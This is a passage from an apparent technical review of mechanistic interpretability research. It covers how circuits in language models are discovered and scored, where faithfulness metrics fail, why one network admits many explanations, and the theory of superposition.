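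A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough to produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. The team therefore defined completeness, which requires the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ to remain similar when they remove the same heads from both. For a set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, the incompleteness score is

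$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. With two identical circuits, removing the known one leaves $C$ with nothing, while $M$ still answers correctly using the other, so the score is large.

A circuit of this size has too many possible sets of heads to test them all. The team first removed random sets and then whole classes, and the scores were small. But when they searched for the sets that would most strongly contradict the claim, they found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore fails its hardest test, and this result alone doesn't show what is missing.

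Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. To test each head, the team looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head as well would make a clear difference. Removing each head in this way changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This standard is lenient because the team could choose a different set for each head, but it does rule out heads with no role at all.

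A smaller circuit that the team built for comparison, without the backup and negative name movers, shows the value of using several tests. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Removing heads at random quickly showed that it was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the most damaging removals.

Perhaps the most convincing evidence is a mistake that the circuit helped the team predict. If GPT-2 finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, then repeating the right name should cause errors. The team introduced John and Mary, added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and then had John give something away. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The team admits that someone could have thought of these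 sentences without knowing the circuit. They also admit that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't cover.

The account also leaves out the MLP layers, which the team kept intact in all the tests above. The model still performed well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first. The 26 heads explain well how information about names moves between positions, but they don't fully explain how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object.

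### Automated discovery

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of patching and a lot of judgment. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole model as a graph $G$ and removes edges one at a time, beginning at the output and working back to the input. Removing an edge means replacing the value that passes along it with the value from a corrupted prompt. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far and $H'$ is the same graph without the next edge, ACDC removes that edge for good when

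$$D(G \,\|\, H') - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC removes an edge if its removal raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.12, but keeps the next edge if removing it would raise the divergence from 0.12 to 0.30. Because ACDC compares each removal with the current graph, many small increases can add up.

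Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they included every type of component in it.

Other results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers that implement a known program, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers when it used logit difference as its metric, because removing them increases the logit difference. With KL divergence it found them, but only at very low thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also point out that the reference circuits were identified by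 people and may contain errors.

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses attribution patching's gradient estimate to score all the edges at once, then keeps those with the highest scores. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* found that EAP matched circuits identified by humans better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, which was surprising because EAP's estimates agree only weakly with exact patching. On the one task where the paper tried it, running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone. A sensible approach is to discard most edges with EAP and test the rest with exact patching.

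A circuit can share most of its parts with the correct one and still fail to do the task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found this when they used edge attribution patching (EAP) on subject-verb agreement, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer too low, and without that edge the circuit didn't work even with hundreds of others included. Their method, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, averaging over five points instead of relying on a single gradient. It ranked that edge highly and found a faithful circuit.

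The averaging also lets EAP-IG use KL divergence. EAP can't, because the divergence on an unmodified run is 0, its minimum, so the gradient is also 0 and EAP would score every edge as irrelevant. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's when both used the task's own metric, often by a wide margin. But on the indirect-object task, whose circuit is the most studied in the field, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 matches the full model, while circuits built from exact patching scores, which are slower to compute, passed 0.8.

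### Comparing the methods

Each of these papers uses its own tasks and scores, so it is hard to tell whether a new method is an improvement. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests all the methods on the same tasks, models and pairs of prompts. It includes two familiar tasks (identifying indirect objects and arithmetic) and two that researchers had hardly studied (simple multiple-choice questions and school-level science questions). The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. A private test set contains names that are absent from the public data.

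The benchmark uses two scores because researchers want circuits for two purposes. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the edges, the scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio measures how well circuits do the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance measures how far their behavior is from the full model's, and 0 is best. A method that leaves out the negative name movers might produce circuits with a faithfulness of 1.2, meaning that their output favors the right name more strongly than the model's does. That raises the performance ratio, but it also adds 0.2 to the distance at each circuit size where it happens.

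Attribution methods such as EAP-IG and methods that train a mask to switch edges on and off did best at finding circuits. A separate track tested how well methods locate a variable inside an activation. Distributed alignment search did best there, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons. The benchmark paper presents the differences between methods as evidence of real progress. That is reasonable, but the benchmark only measures how well methods find parts of a network, and a person still has to work out what the parts do.

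*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Entrants improved their circuits by combining several methods and by dropping components whose effects varied too much between examples. In the other track, methods with non-linear maps made large gains. These gains are hard to interpret unless the entrants also ran their methods on untrained models, because Sutter and colleagues proved that flexible maps can align almost any algorithm with any network.

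A higher score does not always mean a better circuit. Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two equally large circuits scored higher on a standard measure of faithfulness in 13% to 24% of comparisons, depending on the method that produced the circuits.

The benchmark also shows that the choice of model limits the evidence. Most of the classic circuits come from GPT-2 small, which cannot do the tasks people would now like to explain. It answers 92% of the indirect-object prompts correctly but only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions, while Llama-3.1 8B gets 92% of the multiple-choice questions right.

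### Attribution graphs

The circuits so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, and an MLP layer may do many unrelated things. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and others at Anthropic used much smaller parts. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using sparse features, and substituted them for those layers to make a replacement model. An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the answer.

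Transcoders reproduce an MLP layer's output imperfectly, so the graph includes error terms for the difference. If the layer writes a value of 10 in some direction and the transcoder's features account for 8, the error term is 2. Error terms keep the total correct but have no interpretation, so a graph explains little when much of the influence passes through them. Transcoders also share many of the faults of sparse autoencoders, such as splitting one concept into several features.

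The best-known example is the two-step question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" A model could have memorized the answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The Anthropic team's graph supports the second explanation. It contains a group of features for Dallas, another for Texas, one that makes the model name a capital, and one that makes it say "Austin".

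Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated this case study in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using its ordinary neurons instead of transcoders. They also used a replacement model, but theirs keeps every neuron and changes only how the gradient is calculated. For each prompt, it freezes the attention pattern and the non-linear part of each operation at their actual values. The rest is then linear, which makes each neuron's influence easy to compute. The output on that prompt stays exactly the same, and there are no error terms.

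The search returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose descriptions, written by another language model, were particularly meaningful. These neurons fell into the same six groups as the Anthropic team's features. To test the groups, they multiplied each one's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, as the two-step account predicts. Adjusting the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six, the exception being the group for the general idea of a state.

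One neuron in the group that makes the model name a capital was tested on a wider set of 50 questions about different cities. In most of them, changing this neuron's activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the model represents the state and then converts it to a capital, because "Texas" appears as an answer when the last step is disturbed.

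The evidence for the full graph is weaker. Arora and colleagues chose 23 of 257 neurons because the neurons' descriptions made sense, so it is less surprising that they make sense together. Multiplying an activation by −4 also takes it far outside its normal range, which carries the risks that Grant and colleagues describe for unnatural activations.

Freezing the attention patterns also limits the resulting graph, which can show what a head carried from one position to another but not why it attended there. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work almost entirely by changing where other heads attend, so a method that holds attention fixed would miss their main contribution.

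### Circuits made of neurons

Anthropic's team, like most of the field, turned to learned features because they expected single neurons to be too polysemantic to use. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because researchers often used the output of an MLP layer as the neuron baseline. That output mixes all the layer's neurons and lies in the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits of the same quality about 100 times smaller.

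Most of the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features came from how Arora and colleagues scored neurons. Integrated gradients, the usual method, still favoured autoencoder features. When they used the frozen replacement model, which needs one backward pass instead of ten, neurons did as well as autoencoder features. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly when the researchers ablated the rest. Ablating only those 200 removed the behaviour almost completely.

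A circuit of two hundred neurons is small compared with the model, but it's still a lot to read. There are even more connections to read, since Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to pass 80% faithfulness on the same task. They accept that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and propose grouping the neurons and improving the automatic descriptions. The result is strong evidence that the behaviour is concentrated in a small part of the network, but much weaker evidence that people can understand how that part produces it.

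In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers with sparse weights so that their circuits would be sparse from the start. This avoids approximating a finished model with learned features. But a clear circuit in such a model only shows that researchers can build networks with readable circuits, and ordinary models may not have them.

### How much of a model's behaviour do circuits explain?

We can't answer this question from the work above, because the researchers first chose behaviours that seemed likely to have a circuit and then looked for one. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction. They then looked for communities,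 which are groups of neurons that were influential together far more often than expected by chance.

Each community had to pass three causal tests on prompts not used in the search. Removing the community had to change the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers while keeping the community had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged (at most 0.2). Removing those layers' neurons without keeping the community had to change the prediction, since otherwise the second test would be trivial to pass.

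One community of six neurons, one in each of six layers, helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". With the community removed, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". On random prompts that ended in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons did almost nothing. Keeping only those six and four others, out of 86,016 neurons in the same layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. The four others rank among the most influential neurons on more than a fifth of all prompts.

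Removing any one of the six neurons makes almost no difference to the prediction, but removing several at once can change it completely. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, and it differs from the sequence of steps formed by the indirect-object heads. They also found less redundant communities, including one for copying words from earlier in a text, where removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

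Communities of at most 128 neurons passed all the tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. A prompt counts towards this figure even if a community accounts for the contribution of only one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when Shilov and colleagues required at least four layers, and to 3.3% when they required twelve of the model's 32. In a smaller comparison, communities with randomly shuffled neurons covered 2.9% of prompts, against 9.9% for the real ones. The real communities are clearly better than chance, but passing the tests on a prompt doesn't prove that the neurons belong together.

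Most of these behaviours are also simple. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort the communities by function. Of these, 42.3% completed common phrases such as "each other", and 19.5% suppressed particular words. The behaviours that people most often want a circuit to explain are retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and copying. They accounted for 3.7% of the communities and 2.9% of the prompts that the sorted communities covered, or well under 1% of all the prompts tested.

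The true share of behaviour with a small circuit may be much higher than 10.3%. Shilov and colleagues say their figure is not an upper limit, because the search can miss a group of neurons if the data contain too few relevant prompts or if those neurons also belong to another group. The search also covers only MLP neurons at the last token of each prompt, so it would not count the indirect-object circuit, which consists of attention heads that pass information between several positions.

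## Do the scores for circuits pick out the right one?

Most scores for circuits measure faithfulness, but researchers calculate it in several ways. One common score uses KL divergence to compare the probabilities of every possible next token:

$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $p_M$ gives the full model's probabilities on prompt $x$, and $p_{S,a}$ gives the probabilities when only circuit $S$ is left intact and ablation $a$ replaces the rest. The highest possible score is 0, which means that the two always match. Another common score, the recovered logit difference, looks at only two answers:

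$$\frac{\text{circuit's logit for the right answer} - \text{its logit for the wrong one}}{\text{model's logit for the right answer} - \text{its logit for the wrong one}} \times 100\%$$

These scores can disagree. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 80%, "John" 10% and "them" 10%, while the circuit gives 40%, 5% and 55%. "Mary" is eight times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. But its KL score is −0.45, and its top answer is "them".

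### The ablation is part of the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define a test of a circuit. Researchers must choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what values to substitute, which token positions to ablate, which direction to patch in, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

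They then rescored the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%, in several ways. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably, while ablating at every token position lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The test closest to the original claim used particular connections at particular token positions, and its median score was well over 100%.

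A circuit's score can depend heavily on whether researchers keep whole components or only selected connections. In an extreme example from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points when researchers kept every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only those the discovery algorithm had selected.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5 in the full model, and 3.0 and 1.0 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores for the indirect-object circuit. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, with a few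 in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on many prompts.

Miller and colleagues explain part of this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. It outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, so the circuit can leave the connection out. The circuit has to include it if the value is replaced with zero instead, because that removes the position information.

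ACDC did poorly on such transformers when it substituted values from other inputs instead of zeros, because the reference circuits contained the connections needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used reference circuits that matched the ablation, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered them perfectly.

They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. If the rest of the model's activations are replaced with zeros, the indirect-object circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name, whereas averages over similar sentences already supply that information. Different ablations can therefore reasonably give different scores, and researchers can deal with this by stating which task they mean. This doesn't explain why scores still vary between prompts when the ablation is fixed.

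### Published circuits under formal tests

A single faithfulness score also doesn't say how good is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced it with three statistical tests of an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
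- Minimality: no connection matters as little as the connections on a random path added to the circuit.

The tests covered two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Of those four, the induction circuit continues repeated text, the Docstring circuit fills in variable names in Python documentation, and the Greater-Than circuit completes a range of years.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
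|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, and the others come from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

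The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit that did very slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail, because it would never do better than the model. Passing means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss violations.

They therefore added easier tests that compare each circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of connections from the rest of the network. Researchers had clearly found parts of the network that matter for these tasks, but not the exact boundaries of those parts.

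### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so how it ranks them matters more than the scores. In an October 2026 preprint, Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, mainly with KL divergence, then measured its behaviour on 100 others. The behaviour score, $Q$, is usually the percentage of the circuit's answers that match the full model's, including when the model is wrong. For the Greater-Than task, it is the percentage of answers that name a later year. A pair is misranked when the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the lower $Q$.

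They first made circuits by hand, removing some parts of a published circuit and adding the same number from elsewhere in the model. On four tasks with pretrained models, faithfulness scores misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of these edited circuits when the ablation used activations from other prompts. On Greater-Than, replacing activations with zeros instead raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score had a $Q$ that was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

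Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods on the same tasks: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP. Edge-SP trains a mask that switches connections on and off. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two circuits from the same method, with the average loss in $Q$ for the misranked pairs in brackets.

| Method | Activations from other prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0 points) | 42.9% (11.8 points) |
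| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 44.1% (4.1 points) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9 points) | 39.9% (1.4 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1 points) | 37.6% (1.4 points) |

Choosing at random would get about half the pairs wrong, so faithfulness is a useful guide when measured with activations from other prompts, but barely better than chance when measured with zeros. Changing the formula didn't help, since across the four methods the misranking rate with activations from other prompts was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

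The losses in the middle column are small, though. Each circuit is run on most test prompts three times, with activations from three different prompts, so a loss of one point is about three answers out of 300. The rates count any difference in $Q$ beyond a tiny numerical tolerance, so some of the misrankings may be chance differences between two nearly equal circuits. This is especially so for EAP-IG, whose circuits averaged 98% on the indirect-object task and 99.7% on Greater-Than. Some of the losses with zeros are large, which is more worrying.

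$Q$ is itself measured by replacing activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. A faithfulness score that uses the same ablation has an advantage, because it shares any distortion in $Q$. The 53.4% figure therefore shows that a score based on replacing activations with zeros disagrees with a behaviour test based on other prompts, but it doesn't by itself establish which one is wrong. On Miller and colleagues' account, the two ablations define different tasks, so some disagreement is expected.

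Geng and colleagues have better evidence from ten small transformers that researchers had trained to contain a known mechanism. In one of them, the known mechanism matched the model on 99.9% of answers. When they compared it with edited circuits by replacing activations with zeros, the circuit with the lower $Q$ got the higher faithfulness score 71.7% of the time, and in those cases its $Q$ was lower by an average of 61 points. With a gap that large, an edited circuit must often have scored higher than the real mechanism. This was one of the worst cases, however, and the rate was only 1.1% when the replacement activations came from other prompts.

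Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The parts inside a circuit still compute during the test, but some of their inputs come from the ablation, and a circuit may score well because those inputs disrupt it less. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a difference of at least half a point in $Q$, and restored the full model's signals on some connections outside both circuits, leaving the circuits themselves unchanged. In 96 pairs, the circuit with the higher $Q$ then scored higher on faithfulness, on both the original prompts and new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough to correct the ranking.

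This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to these errors. But each pair had up to 50 attempts and needed only one success, so 96 out of 100 is less surprising than it looks. It would help to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may also supply information that a circuit wouldn't compute on its own, so they offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a new score.

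### Many explanations for one network

So far we have assumed that one circuit is right and that the difficulty is recognizing it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could check nearly every possible explanation. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

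They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations, meaning ways of assigning a logic gate to every neuron that fit its activations. To see how one set of neurons can have more than one interpretation, consider a layer with two neurons that compute $a + 2b$ and $2a + b$:

| Inputs $(a, b)$ | First neuron | Second neuron | XOR |
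|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If a neuron counts as "on" above 1.5, the first neuron copies $b$ and the second copies $a$, so the layer has only passed on its inputs. If the threshold is instead 0.5 for the first neuron and 2.5 for the second, the first computes "$a$ or $b$" and the second computes "$a$ and $b$", so the layer has already done most of the computation for XOR. Both readings fit all four inputs, and either one gives later layers enough to compute XOR.

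Interventions can help us choose between the two readings. Suppose the later layers compute $u - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1)$, where $u$ is a third of the sum of the two neurons. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. If we run the network on (0, 1) but set the first neuron to 1, its value on (1, 0), the first reading predicts an output of 0, because $b$ has changed from 1 to 0. The second predicts 1, because "$a$ or $b$" is true of both inputs. The actual output is 2/3, which is closer to 1. If we instead run the network on (1, 0) and give the first neuron its value from (0, 0), the first reading predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. The output is again 2/3, which is now closer to the first reading's prediction, so neither reading fits both swaps.

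In the trained network, though, interventions left many candidates. Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each one passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 matches, including some for both algorithms. These matches use simple ranges of neuron activations, so the problem arises even without the very flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

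Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation.

It is hard to know how far this applies to language models. A network that only computes XOR has a lot of unused capacity. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained the same network on several logic gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would. That seems fair, but we can't infer from their counts how many explanations a language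 model has.

### Circuits that change with the data

Researchers can repeat a circuit search and see whether the result changes, even though they can't list every circuit in a language model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, like an average in an opinion poll. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When EAP was used to estimate this effect, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

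One study made 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts at random from the original, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. It then ran the search for circuits on each dataset and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections would share about 72. Rewording the prompts gave a higher average, 0.80.

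The search settings mattered even more. For the Greater-Than task in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, two settings of the same method gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common. Yet the two circuits' answers differed from the full model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

Other results from the study are weaker evidence, because the circuits were bad and it isn't surprising that bad circuits differ from one another. On the indirect-object task, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also point out that instability doesn't prove there are several equally good explanations, since some of it may come from small samples or poor estimates, which researchers can improve. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard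 index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

### Can several explanations be right?

In their work on XOR, Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. Williams and colleagues accept different descriptions at different levels and for different purposes, which could be a reason not to expect a single explanation, but it doesn't answer the XOR result.

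A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to help us predict and control the model, so it doesn't matter if other explanations do this equally well. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and note that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different entities but make identical predictions. This comparison holds only if the explanations agree on every test. The two readings of the XOR layer agreed on all four inputs but disagreed when we swapped an activation. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour also needs to know whether a second circuit can take over when the first is gone.

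Many of the circuits researchers find may be variants of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports on 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D", later sees "A B C" and has to continue with "D". Some searches used common words and others used rare words, and the circuits they returned looked specialized. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate mechanisms.

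This is encouraging, but copying is a very simple task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable in function. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits are variants of the same mechanism, for example by running each one on the prompts used to find the other.

When several circuits pass, Joshi and colleagues recommend describing all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For the copying task, this would mean reporting the connections that most searches find and treating the rest as uncertain.

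## What is superposition, and what has been proved about it?

Most published circuits consist of attention heads, MLP layers or neurons, which are poor units of analysis if superposition is common. Theorists have proved a good deal about when a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but nearly all of these results concern an idealized model in which we know the features in advance.

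### A definition in terms of directions

In this model, every input has $d$ features with values $f_1, \dots, f_d$, and the network has only $m$ dimensions to store them in, where $m < d$. Each feature gets a direction $w_i$. The activation vector $h$ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i$$

The columns of the matrix $W$ are the directions. At most $m$ directions can be at right angles to one another, so some of the $d$ directions must overlap. When we read one feature from $h$, we also pick up some of the features that overlap with it. Researchers call this interference.

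A decoder, or readout, is any function that estimates the feature values from $h$. If $\hat f_i$ is its estimate of feature $i$, its score on that feature is the share of the variance that it explains:

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues adopt a definition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

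- each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other direction in the set, and
- a single decoder recovers every feature with a score of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, for some chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The first condition excludes features at right angles, even if the neurons are polysemantic, and the second excludes features that the network has packed too closely for any method to separate.

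Neither condition requires more features than dimensions. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), so $h = (f_1 + f_2,\ f_2)$. The directions overlap, but we can read both features exactly, since the second coordinate is $f_2$ and the first minus the second is $f_1$. These features satisfy the definition even though there is a dimension for each. Shi and colleagues therefore also count how many features a decoder can recover per dimension, and only a count above 1 shows that the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

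Superposition also has an older meaning. Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition says that the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and of B. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), who quote this definition in *From superposition to sparse codes*, found that it roughly held in an image network. The network's activations for a picture of an elephant with a pink ball were close to the sum of its activations for an elephant and for a pink ball. This is some evidence for the sum in $h = Wf$, but it doesn't test whether there are more features than dimensions.

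### Two features in one dimension

The simplest case is a network that stores two features in one number, like the one that stored cars as +1 and dogs as −1. Suppose the features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent, and each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. The ReLU decoder estimates $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

| $(f_1, f_2)$ | Probability | $h$ | ReLU estimates of $(f_1, f_2)$ | Best linear estimate of $f_1$ |
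|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | $p$ |
| (1, 0) | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | (1, 0) | $p + 0.5$ |
| (0, 1) | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | (0, 1) | $p - 0.5$ |
| (1, 1) | $p^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | $p$ |

As with the cars and dogs, the ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are present. No decoder can fix this, because $h$ is also 0 when both are absent. The average squared error for each feature is $p^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so

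$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If each feature is present on 20% of inputs, the score is 0.75. At 5% it is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder doesn't benefit from rarity. Its best estimate of $f_1$ is $h/2 + p$, which is about 0.5 when only the first feature is present and about −0.5 when only the second is. Write $v$ for the variance of each feature. The variance of $h$ is $2v$, and the best linear score is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$:

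$$R^2 = \frac{v^2}{v \cdot 2v} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This is true for every $p$, so a linear decoder always leaves half the variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent. A network with a ReLU after the probe's location might read it almost perfectly.

### When does training lead to sharing?

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of feature values and then reconstruct it, using the formula

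$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

Each feature was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimized the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by that feature's importance $I_i$.

Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never reduces the error, and the best network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the trained networks did the same as long as the features were nonzero on every input. But when Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the features began to share dimensions. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began sharing first and the most important ones last.

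We can see why from the case of two features in one dimension. Suppose errors on the second feature count $I$ times as much as errors on the first. Dropping the second feature, so that the network always reports it as 0, costs $Ip$. Dropping the first costs $p$. Sharing costs $(1 + I)p^2$, because both estimates are wrong when both features are present. Sharing is therefore cheapest when

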